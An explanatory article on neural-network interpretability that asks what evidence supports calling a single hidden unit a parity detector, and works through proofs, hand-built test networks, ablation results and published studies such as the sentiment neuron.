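# Whether a single hidden unit can be called a parity detector, and what evidence the claim needs

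## What it means to call a hidden unit a parity detector

An artificial neural network turns a list of input numbers into an output through many small intermediate calculations. Each of these calculations is a *hidden unit*, or neuron, and its value on a given input is its *activation*. In the most common design, a unit multiplies each number it receives by a *weight*, adds the products and a constant (the *bias*), and applies an *activation function* to the total. Training adjusts the weights and biases to make the outputs correct, but it does not assign roles to individual units. A researcher who wants to know how a trained network reaches its answers therefore has to examine the units afterwards, and often names some of them.

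The parity of a string of bits is whether it contains an odd or even number of ones. For example, 0110 contains two ones and is even, while 0111 contains three and is odd. With only two bits, "odd" means that exactly one bit is a one, which is exclusive-or (XOR). Suppose a researcher trains a network on four-bit strings and finds a hidden unit whose activation is high on the odd strings and low on the even ones. Calling this unit a *parity detector* is a *mechanistic claim*, a claim about what a part of the network computes and how the network uses the result, but the researcher has so far observed only a pattern of activity.

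Parity is convenient for studying such claims because it is exact. A researcher can test all sixteen four-bit strings, and none is a borderline case. Parity also has no easy approximation. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) pointed out in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* that the most similar inputs, those that differ in a single bit, always need different answers. When the bits are independent and equally likely to be on or off, no proper subset of them gives any information about the parity of the whole string, as Zhang and Liu (2026) note in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* for the version of the task they trained networks on.

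### What a researcher can measure

*Correlation* is the easiest measurement to make. The researcher records the unit's activation on every input and computes a number from −1 to 1 for how closely the activation rises and falls with parity. A value of 1 means that the activation takes one level on all odd strings and a lower level on all even ones; −1 means the reverse. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) states that when all strings are equally likely, the parity of one set of bits has zero correlation with the parity of any other set. A unit that depends on only three of the four bits, in whatever way, therefore has zero correlation with four-bit parity. A nonzero correlation over all sixteen strings shows that the unit depends on every bit, but not that it follows parity.

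A correlation reduces sixteen activations to one number. An *activation profile* keeps more of the detail by showing how the unit's activation varies with the number of bits that are on. A unit that follows parity has a zigzag profile, with low activation at zero, two and four bits and high activation at one and three.

Both of these measurements observe the network without changing it. In an *ablation*, the researcher replaces the unit's activation with a fixed value, lets the rest of the network run, and measures how the output changes. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares this method to lesion studies in neuroscience, where a deficit in behaviour after damage to a brain region is grounds for assuming that the region was involved. The fixed value is often zero or the unit's average over many inputs. Some researchers instead add random noise or substitute an activation from a different input.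 In a *swap intervention*, which develops this last method, the researcher runs the network on one input, gives the unit the value it has on another, chosen input, and checks whether the output changes as expected from the substituted value. Other names for this are interchange intervention and activation patching.

*Saliency* measures how much a small change in a number, or the flip of one input bit, would change a unit or an output further along. For parity, flipping any single bit of any string must reverse the output completely, as Peri, Febbe and Fanelli (2026) stress in *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds*. By contrast, a unit that is on when three or more bits are on changes only when a flip moves the count between two and three.

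### Three claims under one name

Someone who says "this unit is a parity detector" may mean any of three things.

- *Tracking.* The unit's activity follows parity. There is some cut-off such that the activation lies above it on every odd string and below it on every even string, or the other way round.
- *Computing.* The unit works out parity from what it receives. Its own weights, bias and activation function turn inputs that are not yet parity into a value that is.
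- *Use.* The rest of the network treats the unit's value as parity. Whatever depends on the unit depends on it as the answer to the question "odd or even?", so that a changed value leads to the output that the other parity would have produced.

A unit that computes parity also tracks it, but the other inferences between tracking, computing and being used fail. A unit can track parity by copying a unit in the previous layer, in which case the earlier unit is the place to look for the computation. The copying unit may still be the only route by which parity reaches the output, so the network can use a unit for parity even if that unit doesn't compute it. A unit can also compute parity and track it perfectly while nothing downstream depends on it.

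Trained networks also show a gap between tracking and use, for features much messier than parity. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) studies language models whose units are built to be readable as logical formulas. One unit distinguishes function words ("the", "of") from content words. The paper reports that ablating that unit's contribution changed the model's next-word predictions by less than a thousandth of a nat, which is negligible on the usual scale of prediction error. But removing the function-versus-content distinction from the whole layer's output did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of the same size. The paper concludes that the unit's firing is good evidence that the model is using the feature at that point, but poor evidence that the model needs this unit. A label such as "function-word detector" doesn't distinguish between these two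 claims.

The claim that a hidden unit computes parity cannot be true of most units in a network's first hidden layer.

### Why an ordinary first-layer unit cannot compute parity

Take a unit that receives two bits directly. Its weights are w₁ and w₂, its bias is b, and its activation function f never falls as its argument rises. On the inputs 00, 10, 01 and 11 the totals that go into f are

b,  b + w₁,  b + w₂,  b + w₁ + w₂.

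Suppose the activation is higher on the odd inputs (10 and 01) than on the even ones (00 and 11). Since f never falls, a higher activation requires a larger total. Comparing 10 with 00 gives b + w₁ > b, so w₁ > 0. Comparing 01 with 11 gives b + w₂ > b + w₁ + w₂, so w₁ < 0, which contradicts the first result.

Switching on the first bit would have to raise the total when the second bit is off and lower it when the second bit is on. A single weight can't do both, because it has only one sign. If the unit is meant to be high on even inputs instead, or if f never rises, both requirements reverse and the contradiction remains. With more than two bits, holding all but two of them off leaves the same XOR problem.

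The argument assumes only that f never decreases as its input grows. It therefore covers the on-off step, the S-shaped logistic function, the hyperbolic tangent, and the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs zero for negative totals and the total itself otherwise. Rumelhart and colleagues restricted their training method to differentiable, nondecreasing functions, so the argument applies to every hidden unit in their parity networks that was connected directly to the bits.

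The result goes back to *Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969), a mathematical study of the simplest learning machines, in which parity is one of the best-known examples. Papert later wrote in *One AI or Many?* (Daily Papert) that the book had shown serious limits on one-layer perceptrons. This is much narrower than the conclusion many readers drew, that neural networks were a dead end. The narrower conclusion matters for naming units because it concerns what a single unit can do with raw bits and leaves open what several units can do together.

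On four bits, a unit that turns on when three or more bits are 1 matches parity on 11 of the 16 strings, if "on" counts as "odd". It is correct on the four strings with three ones, the six with two and the one with none. No choice of weights and cut-off does better with a nondecreasing f. So if a researcher finds a first-layer ReLU or logistic unit that seems to match parity on 15 of the 16 strings, either the measurement is wrong or the unit receives something other than the raw bits.

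### Two ways round the proof

The proof assumes that the unit adds up raw bits and that its activation function is monotonic. Dropping either assumption makes a parity unit possible.

A unit in a later layer receives the activations of other units, which can contain combinations of bits that no weighted sum of the bits provides. Rumelhart and colleagues give the smallest example. One hidden unit is on only when both bits are on. The output unit adds the two bits, subtracts twice the value of that hidden unit, and comes on when the total exceeds 0.5. For 00 the total is 0, for 10 and 01 it is 1, and for 11 it is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The output unit is an ordinary threshold unit, and it computes XOR because one of its three inputs is already the conjunction of the two bits.

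The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) builds parity for a string of any length by connecting two-input XOR networks, using a number of units proportional to the number of bits. Each XOR network outputs the parity of the bits that feed it. With four bits, a unit halfway through the full network may perfectly detect the parity of the first two bits but have exactly zero correlation with the parity of all four. A claim that a unit is a parity detector therefore needs to specify which bits.

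The other way out is an activation function that goes up and down. Claret, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Per-Node Activation Function Evolution in Indirectly Encoded Substrates*, give the cleanest case. Set every weight to π and the bias to zero, and let the activation function be the cosine. With k bits on, the activation is

cos(πk) = (−1)ᵏ,

which is 1 for an even count and −1 for an odd one. Half of one minus this value is the parity, for any number of bits, from one hidden unit that sees nothing but raw input.

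Barak and colleagues studied a wider range of single-unit constructions on *sparse parity*, where only a few of the input bits matter and the network has to discover which. As the appendix to *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* explains, parity is a function of the sum of the relevant bits, though not a threshold on it, so a single unit can compute parity if its activation function takes the right value at each possible sum. A piecewise-linear zigzag with enough turns works for a fixed number of relevant bits, as does a polynomial of matching degree. An endless zigzag or a sine wave works for any number. Barak and colleagues then trained such networks from random starting weights by ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the error. With 10, 20 or 30 input bits and two, three or four relevant ones, each architecture they list reached full accuracy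 in at least 5 of 25 trials for at least one learning rate. Single-unit solutions can therefore be learned as well as constructed by hand. *Growing Cosine Unit* (2021) reports a similar result on a smaller problem, in which one neuron with the activation function z·cos(z) learned XOR from the four examples.

Barak and colleagues call these activation functions non-standard, and few networks in practical use have them. GELU, an activation function common in language models, is a mild exception because it dips slightly below zero before it rises. The dip is enough for two bits. With a bias of 0 and both weights at −0.75, the activation is 0 on the input 00, about −0.17 on 10 and 01, and about −0.10 on 11, so a cut-off at −0.13 separates odd from even. A single dip is not enough for three bits, because the activation would have to reverse direction more often than it does.

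The choice of activation function also affects what a search finds. Claret and colleagues evolved small networks by selection and mutation instead of training them by gradient descent, and gave all units in a network the same activation function. All 30 runs with the sine function solved four-bit parity, but no run did with any of nine monotonic functions, including the hyperbolic tangent and ReLU. Claret and colleagues limit this result to evolutionary search in sparse networks, because gradient descent on a wide enough layer of hyperbolic-tangent units solved parity for up to eight bits, though the units had to work together to do so.

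### How a network gets parity right with no parity unit in it

The way they can do it has been on record since the 1980s. Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden layer on parity problems of two to eight bits, with no direct connections from input to output, and described the scheme that the trained networks converged on. The hidden units count. For four bits, call them h₁ to h₄, where the *count unit* h_k is 1 when at least k bits are on and 0 otherwise. Each is a plain threshold on the sum of the bits. The output adds them with alternating signs:

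s = h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − h₄,

and the answer is "odd" when s exceeds 0.5.

| Bits on | Number of strings | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each additional 1 in the string turns on one more hidden unit, and the alternating signs make the total switch between 0 and 1. No single hidden unit tracks parity, but each correlates with it. Calculated directly over the sixteen strings, the correlations are about +0.26 for h₁, −0.40 for h₂, +0.40 for h₃ and −0.26 for h₄. A researcher who looked only at correlations might well call h₃ a weak parity detector, although what it detects, without error, is whether the string has at least three 1s.

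In the four-bit network whose activations Rumelhart and colleagues printed, the number of hidden units that came on equalled the number of zeros in the string, rather than ones, after 2,825 presentations of each of the sixteen strings. They add that which units came on depended only on the count and not on which bits were on.

Peri and colleagues prove that N ReLU hidden units also suffice for N-bit parity. Every incoming weight is 1, so all hidden units receive the same sum, which is the number of 1s in the input. Staggered biases make each unit start to rise at a different count. The activations at the N + 1 possible counts, with the output bias included, form an invertible matrix, so there are output weights that make the output alternate as the count increases. These units are graded instead of on-off, but each still rises steadily with the count once it starts, and none follows parity.

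Training may not find a construction even when one exists. In experiments by Peri and colleagues, networks with 10 or 16 hidden units handled fewer bits than they could have in theory. For sparse parity with three relevant bits, *A Tale of Two Circuits* (2023) gives a four-unit solution that its trained networks never learned.

A recent rerun of the 1986 experiment produced a more mixed set of hidden units. *N-bit parity*, part of cybertronai's *Hinton Problems* (2026), a public catalogue of reimplemented experiments, trained a network with four inputs and four logistic hidden units. In the featured run, the network gave the correct answer on all 16 strings after about 2,300 passes through the data. Two of the hidden units had become count units, one of them reversed so that it switched off as the count rose. The other two were not count units. Their activations, averaged over strings with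 the same count, peaked at intermediate counts, and one of them responded strongly only to some of the odd strings.

An AI coding agent produced the informal rerun in a session of about 25 minutes. It differs from the original in important ways, with inputs of −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1, and starting biases spread out to favour count units. If anything, the second change makes the result stronger evidence, because half of the hidden units still did not become count units. This was not just one unlucky run. cybertronai scored how steadily each unit's average activation moved with the count, with 1 for a perfectly steady rise or fall. Over ten random starts, the average per network ranged from 0.20 to 0.90, with a median of 0.60. The count-unit scheme is best taken as one very clear solution that training can reach. The impossibility proof holds for every run, since all of these hidden units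 apply a logistic function to a weighted sum of the bits.

### Four networks with known answers

Trained networks make poor test cases for a method of naming units, because nobody knows in advance which names are correct. The four networks below avoid this problem because they are built by hand. They all take four bits and share the count units h₁ to h₄ and the alternating sum s. If a network has a unit p, then p is an ordinary threshold unit in a second hidden layer that equals 1 when s exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. It can compute parity because it is in a later layer.

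- The *count network* is the 1986 construction. It has no unit p, and its output is "odd" when s exceeds 0.5.
- The *single-carrier network* adds p, and its output depends on nothing else: it is "odd" when p is on.
- The *bystander network* also has p, with the same incoming weights, but the connection from p to the output has weight zero. The output is "odd" when s exceeds 0.5, exactly as in the count network.
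- The *duplicate network* has two copies, p₁ and p₂, each connected to the count units in the same way as p. The output is "odd" if either copy is on.

The three claims come apart across these networks as follows.

| Network | Unit | Tracks parity | Computes parity from the count units | Output depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | h₁, h₂, h₃ or h₄ | no | no | yes, as a count |
| Single-carrier | p | yes | yes | yes, on p alone |
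| Bystander | p | yes | yes | no |
| Duplicate | p₁ or p₂ | yes | yes | yes, together with the other copy |

The figures for these networks come from direct calculation over the sixteen inputs and can be checked by hand. All four networks give the right answer on every string, so we can't distinguish them by their outputs. In the single-carrier, bystander and duplicate networks, the parity units also have identical incoming weights and identical activations on every input. Correlation, the activation profile and the unit's saliency with respect to the input bits are therefore the same in all three, and any difference between these networks must come from what happens after the unit.

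Trained networks that behave alike can differ in much the same way. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to report the parity of the bits seen so far. All 30 reached perfect accuracy. The researchers then used swap interventions to find the smallest set of hidden units that carried the parity in each network, counting a set as sufficient if the swap produced the predicted output more than 90 per cent of the time. No network had a single unit that was sufficient. Ten needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four.

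## The view that a reliable response to parity is enough

The single-carrier, bystander and duplicate networks each have a unit that tracks parity perfectly. On the most permissive view, this is enough to call the unit a parity detector, whether or not anything downstream depends on it.

### The case for naming a unit by its response

The practice comes from the study of single nerve cells. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded the activity of individual fibres in a frog's optic nerve. They looked for the stimulus that produced the largest response in a fibre, then for the aspect of it that mattered, meaning that varying everything else made little difference. One type of fibre responded best to a small dark object that entered its part of the visual field, stopped, and then moved about intermittently. Changes in the lighting or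 movement in the background did not affect the response. They call these fibres "convexity detectors" and admit that they were tempted to call them "bug perceivers", in a passage that appears in Active Archives' *A system for detecting an accessible bug*.

The first of those names describes a feature of the image, while the second suggests what the frog gets out of it. Someone who thinks a reliable response is enough is defending only the first kind of name. The frog experiments still set a stricter standard than correlation, because the response has to stay much the same when everything except the named feature changes. A parity unit's activation should therefore depend only on whether the number of on bits is odd or even, not on how many or which bits are on.

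Barlow, in *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), gave a theoretical reason to expect such cells. One of his five "dogmas" is that the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible. If that is right, each active neuron carries a good deal of content, and it makes sense to describe the system by naming neurons one by one. Morcos and Leavitt, in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), say that the habit of describing artificial units by what they respond to comes from this literature, and they use its term for the property, *selectivity*.

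A modern version of the practice uses *probes*, simple classifiers trained to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) restricted their probes to a few units at a time, and in the strictest case to one. They looked for more than 100 properties of text in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One unit they found was active almost only on French text. The main exceptions were French names and other strongly French words in non-French text. They recorded the unit's activation on every *token* (a word or piece of a word), which ruled out, for example, that it responded only to French nouns.

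Gurnee and colleagues identified units that respond to French text and also tested the effect of setting them to zero. This raised the prediction error on French text by 8 per cent in the smallest model but by only 0.2 per cent in the largest. If a reliable response is enough, "French neuron" is an equally correct label in both models.

Other cases from Gurnee and colleagues show how hard it is to establish what a unit in a language model responds to. One unit scored above 0.95 out of 1 as a detector of research paper titles on the probe's data, but paper titles made up less than half of its activations. Most of the rest were section titles, which were too rare in the probe's data for the error to show. Another unit distinguished particular two-word phrases almost perfectly in the test data, but in a larger body of text it also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. The researchers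 therefore say it is extremely difficult to prove that a unit responds to only one thing, since its other triggers may be too rare to appear in a sample.

Four-bit parity is the best possible case for the view that a reliable response is enough, because a researcher can test all sixteen inputs. If a unit separates odd from even on every one, then the part of the network between the input bits and that unit computes parity, since a function is defined by its values on all its inputs. No later experiment can overturn this conclusion, but it leaves open whether the unit itself does the computing and whether the network uses the result.

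### Agreement, correlation and the activation profile

To measure *agreement*, the researcher chooses a cut-off, reads any activation above it as "odd", and counts the strings on which this reading is correct. The researcher also counts agreement for the inverted reading, because a unit that is low on odd strings is just as informative as one that is high on them. The table gives both figures, calculated directly over the sixteen strings, for the four count units, for p, and for a unit q that belongs to none of the four networks. Like p, q is a threshold unit in the second hidden layer, but it has no connection to h₄ and turns on when h₁ − h₂ + h₃ exceeds 0.5.

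| Unit | Activation at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 bits on | Agreement with "odd" | Agreement when inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 9 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| h₂ | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 5 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| h₃ | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 11 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| h₄ | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 7 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| p | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| q | 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 | 15 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

Two of the count units match parity on 11 of the 16 strings, or 69 per cent, although neither computes it. With its output inverted, h₂ correctly classifies the four strings with one bit on, the six with two and the one with four. It does this well because two-bit strings are the largest group. A unit that switches on just before or just after that group classifies the whole group correctly, along with the strings on the other side of its threshold that have an odd number of bits on.

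The same calculation works for any length. On strings of n bits, a unit that turns on when at least k bits are on agrees with "odd" on

2ⁿ⁻¹ + (−1)ᵏ⁻¹ · C(n − 1, k − 1)

strings, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The first term is half of all the strings, which is what guessing would achieve, and the second is the count unit's advantage or disadvantage. With three bits, the majority unit (k = 2) agrees on 4 − 2 = 2 strings, so its inverse agrees on 6 of 8. With ten bits the best count unit reaches 638 of 1,024, or 62 per cent, and with twenty bits about 59 per cent. A score of 69 per cent is therefore unremarkable on four-bit strings, but out of reach for any count unit on ten-bit strings. All these figures give every string equal weight, and a test set that favours some counts over others will change them.

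The activation profile separates the two kinds of unit much more clearly than the agreement score, because a parity unit's profile changes at every step of the count and a count unit's changes only once. The profile also shows that q follows parity up to three bits and then fails to switch off at four. This makes q an exact detector of a count of one, three or four, though a researcher who saw only the score of "15 of 16" might attribute the mismatch to noise.

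Even among good candidates, ranking by correlation with parity can put a unit that makes an error above one that makes none. Unit q makes an error, but its correlation is 0.88. A graded unit with activation 0 on all even strings, 0.2 on strings with one bit on and 1 on strings with three has a correlation of only 0.73, although any cut-off between 0 and 0.2 separates odd from even without a mistake. A better measure for this purpose is the lowest activation on any odd string minus the highest on any even string. This gap is 1 for p, 0.2 for the graded unit and 0 for q. A unit that is high on odd strings tracks parity if and only if the gap is above zero.

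The graded unit tracks parity, but it wouldn't fully meet the frog researchers' standard, because its activation also depends on whether one bit or three are on. A later unit could be using that difference, so a convincing profile needs two well-separated values as well as a zigzag.

Averaging a unit's activations at each count can also hide what the unit does. For example, a unit that computes the XOR of the first two bits and has no connection to the other two has average activations of 0, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5 and 0 at counts of zero to four. These averages form a smooth hump that makes the unit look tuned to middling counts, but it is always fully on or fully off. Plotting all sixteen activations, grouped by count, avoids this mistake.

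### Finding a parity unit by luck

Researchers rarely begin with a single unit. They search a whole layer and report the unit that matches best, so the score they report is the largest of many. Suppose a layer has 128 units that have nothing to do with parity and behave like independent coin flips on each of the sixteen strings. For any one unit, the probability of matching either parity or its inverse on at least 13 strings is

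2 × (1 + 16 + 120 + 560) / 65,536 ≈ 0.021.

The probability that at least one of the 128 does so is 1 − (1 − 0.021)¹²⁸, or about 94 per cent with the unrounded figure. On average, between two and three units would do so. The probability that at least one unit would score 15 or more by chance is about 6 per cent, and the probability of at least one perfect score is about 0.4 per cent. By the usual 5 per cent standard, only a perfect score is too unlikely to attribute to chance among 128 units.

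*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a well-known example of this error in brain imaging. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis tested many small regions of the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so it reported that some regions responded to the emotional content. *The Dead Salmons* reproduces the effect in BERT, a language model, after replacing all its trained weights with random ones. Several patterns of activity still correlated "significantly" with whether a film review was positive or negative. The paper acknowledges that a standard correction for multiple comparisons solves the problem in that case.

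Such a correction does not help when the random network carries the information. In a second experiment, *The Dead Salmons* trained probes for sentiment on each layer of the real BERT and of 100 versions with random weights. The probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those on the random versions. Words such as "awful" are already in the input, and random layers preserve enough of this information for a probe to find it. The paper also cites Heap and colleagues (2025), who found apparently interpretable features in random language models using sparse autoencoders, a method that searches for nameable features in combinations of units.

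The remedy is to repeat the whole search, including the choice of the best unit, in B untrained networks with random weights and the same design as the trained one. If b of them contain a unit that matches parity at least as well as the trained network's unit, the estimated probability of such a result without training is (1 + b)/(B + 1). With B = 20 and b = 0, this is 1/21, or just under 5 per cent.

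Untrained networks are a better baseline than coin flips because their units have structure. In a first hidden layer of ordinary units, no unit can match parity on more than 11 of the 16 strings, so the coin-flip calculation overstates the risk of a chance match there. But a unit whose four input weights are each +1 or −1 will, with a suitable bias, match parity or its inverse on 11 strings. A wide enough layer with random weights and biases will contain units that score 11, so that score is no evidence that training has produced anything related to parity.

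*The Dead Salmons* suggests that a useful contrast to its language tasks would be a task where a weighted sum of the inputs does not already give the answer. Parity is such a task, but a probe that reads many units at once can still find it in a random network. If a layer contains sixteen units whose activation patterns over the sixteen strings are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), then some weighted sum of the units equals parity exactly, even if the network was never trained. A single unit is less likely to match parity by accident, which is a point in favour of the single-unit version of the claim.

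Researchers can also choose the unit on some inputs and test it on others. If they select the best of the coin-flip units using eight strings, it will match parity on an average of four of the other eight, and it will match on seven or more about 3.5 per cent of the time. Longer strings make the check stronger. Across all 1,024 ten-bit strings, the chance that any of 128 coin-flip units matches parity on at least 60 per cent is below one in a million.

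The selection effect weakens some claims more than others. If a unit matches parity on all sixteen strings and there are no other inputs, then it tracks parity, however the researcher found it. Luck could only explain why the unit is there. A unit that scores 13 does not track parity exactly, and a researcher may mistake a chance resemblance for an imperfect parity unit. Training the network again from other random starting weights helps show whether the unit is there by luck, because a lucky match is unlikely to keep reappearing.

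Morcos and Leavitt object more broadly to searching for selective neurons. They classify "if feature selectivity is important, we should find feature-selective neurons" as a weak hypothesis because it doesn't indicate how many such neurons to expect by chance. It also doesn't account for the possibility that selective neurons exist without being important. A baseline addresses only the first problem.

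### The sentiment neuron

The best-known single-unit label in a language model passes several of these tests. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They gave it no information about which reviews were favourable. When they trained a simple classifier to predict sentiment from the network's units, most of its predictive power came from one unit.

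After the network processed film reviews from IMDB, this unit's activations fell into two clearly separated clusters, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A single cut-off classified 92.30 per cent of the test reviews correctly, while a classifier with access to all 4,096 units classified 92.88 per cent correctly. Radford and colleagues took the small difference to suggest that this one unit held almost all the information about sentiment. They also fixed the unit's value while the network generated text, and the reviews were mostly positive at +1 and mostly negative at −1. The response view doesn't require this further evidence about whether the network uses the unit.

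Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested how much classification accuracy depended on the sentiment neuron. They trained classifiers on all the units, on all except the sentiment neuron, and on the sentiment neuron alone, using four sets of reviews. The table gives each classifier's accuracy in per cent.

| Units available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon customer reviews | IMDB |
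|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Leaving out the sentiment neuron lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on three of the datasets and slightly raised it on the fourth. Using the neuron alone lowered accuracy by about three points on every dataset except IMDB, the one Radford and colleagues had used for their comparison. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on 100 randomly chosen units each, and most outperformed the sentiment neuron. The claim that the unit's activation follows sentiment is well supported, with accuracies between 84 and 92 per cent, but it looks wrong to say that the unit contains nearly everything the network has retained about sentiment.

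Donnelly and Roegiest trained the network again and found a strongly predictive unit, as Nvidia had in an earlier reproduction, so the unit was also not an accident of one training run. In both cases, however, its value was high for negative reviews instead of positive ones.

Morcos and Leavitt cite this work as showing that ablating the neuron hardly affects the network's ability to detect sentiment. That slightly overstates the result. Donnelly and Roegiest trained a new classifier without the unit among its inputs, but they did not set the unit to zero in the running language model. Their result shows that other units also carry sentiment, just as p₂ carries parity in the duplicate network when a researcher leaves out p₁. It does not show whether the language model relied on the sentiment neuron to predict text.

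Another of their experiments affects what the label should be. When they added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence from the Stanford set, the accuracy of the classifier that used all the units fell from 91.76 to 52.17 per cent, close to guessing. The network's state at the end of a text evidently depends heavily on the last few words. Radford and colleagues had described the sentiment neuron as an estimate of the *local* sentiment, updated as the network reads. "Local sentiment" is a more accurate name for such a response than "the sentiment of the review", but the difference shows only on inputs where the two disagree, just as q and a true parity unit differ only on 1111.

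### Testing written descriptions of neurons

The sentiment neuron is one carefully chosen unit, but in 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published descriptions of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4, a more capable model, wrote each description from examples of text that activated the neuron. Bills and colleagues scored each description by having GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activations on ten passages, then measuring the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

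Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked 300 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8, a level that only 0.6 per cent of the neurons reached. They took each description to mean that the neuron is active on everything the description covers and on nothing else. To test the first half, they put words that fitted the description into new sentences and checked whether the neuron was active. To test the second, they searched a large body of text for passages where the neuron was active and checked whether these fitted the description.

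On average, the neurons were active on 64 per cent of the examples that the descriptions covered, and the descriptions covered 50 per cent of the examples on which the neurons were active. The average combined score (F1, which is low if either figure is low) was 0.56, compared with zero for descriptions paired with neurons at random. For instance, a neuron that GPT-4 had associated with days of the week was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia. The descriptions contain information about the neurons, but even the most highly rated are often wrong about what makes a neuron respond.

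The original score missed these errors because it was calculated from ten passages, five with the highest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the description "2000 and 2001". The error can show up only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance of catching the error is about 0.5 per cent. In their sample, the original scores had almost no correlation with the new ones (−0.1). Parity avoids this problem only if the researcher tests every count, since a sample of four-bit strings that omits 1111 would give q a perfect score.

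Combining neurons raised the score but narrowed the advantage over randomly chosen neurons. A probe trained to combine sixteen neurons with similar descriptions scored 0.73, compared with 0.69 for sixteen randomly chosen neurons.

Huang and colleagues then used swap interventions to test whether the model used the neurons as described. For example, if a neuron carries the year in the prompt "The year after 2023 is", giving it the value it takes when the year is 2000 should make the model answer 2001. For most concepts they tested, swapping the neurons whose descriptions best matched the concept had about as much effect as swapping the same number of random neurons. Descriptions involving numbers did somewhat better.

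Huang and colleagues also selected neurons by measured response, taking those that were high on words for the concept and low on other words in the test. Swapping these neurons changed the answers far more often than swapping either of the other groups. In the first layer, the top 20 per cent by this criterion accounted for 80 per cent of the effect of swapping the whole layer. A carefully measured response is therefore a useful guide to where the model handles a concept, and a much better one than a plausible sentence about a handful of examples. But 20 per cent of a layer is hundreds of neurons, and Huang and colleagues did not find a single neuron in any of the tasks whose value was enough to change the answer as its label predicted.

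## The view that the network must fail without the unit

In the bystander network, p tracks parity perfectly but has no effect on the output. Calling p a parity detector would not explain the network's answers, which come from the count units. On a stricter view, a unit should therefore not be called a parity detector until an experiment shows that the network's performance depends on it.

The argument for this requirement is that researchers name hidden units to explain what a network does and to predict how a change would affect it, and a unit that tracks parity but that the network doesn't use does not help with either. Recording a unit's activity can't show that the network doesn't use it, but removing p distinguishes the bystander network from the single-carrier network. The requirement also makes the label testable, because anyone who calls a unit a parity detector predicts that the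 network will fail without it.

Someone who thinks a reliable response is enough can accept all of this and still call p a parity detector. The disagreement is over whether the name describes the unit alone or its role in the network. A mechanistic claim covers both, so it needs some evidence about the unit's effect downstream.

### Three ways to remove a unit

A unit can't be absent from a running network, because later units take its output as input. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that transformers, the design behind most current language models, have no null value, so an ablation must substitute some other value. Three choices of substitute are common.

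- *Zero ablation* sets the unit to 0 on every input.
- *Mean ablation* sets it to its average over a chosen collection of inputs.
- *Resampled ablation* sets it to the value it takes on another input, drawn at random each time.

In each case, the later units then recalculate from the replacement value. The table gives directly calculated counts of how many of the sixteen strings the test networks still classify correctly. For resampled ablation, the replacement is equally likely to come from any of the sixteen strings, and the figure is the average over all possible draws.

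| Network | Unit removed | Zero | Mean | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | h₁ | 8 | 15 | 14.6 |
| Count | h₂ | 9 | 12 | 11.1 |
| Count | h₃ | 12 | 12 | 11.1 |
| Count | h₄ | 15 | 15 | 14.6 |
| Single-carrier | p | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Bystander | p | 16 | 16 | 16 |

Ablation classifies p correctly in both networks that contain it, but it also makes h₁ look like a parity unit. h₁ indicates only that at least one bit is on. With h₁ set to zero, the total in the count network becomes −h₂ + h₃ − h₄, which is never positive, so the network always outputs "even". The single-carrier network also always outputs "even" when p is set to zero. Because the two damaged networks give the same output on all sixteen strings, their errors cannot show which one lost a parity unit. A fall to chance under zero ablation is therefore not evidence that a unit carries parity.

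*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) helps explain what went wrong by splitting a component's activation into an average and the variation around it. Zero ablation removes both, but mean ablation removes only the variation. The average of h₁ is 15/16, so setting it to zero mostly removes a constant that the output depends on, much as deleting a bias would. Mean ablation keeps that constant, and the network then fails on only one string, 0000.

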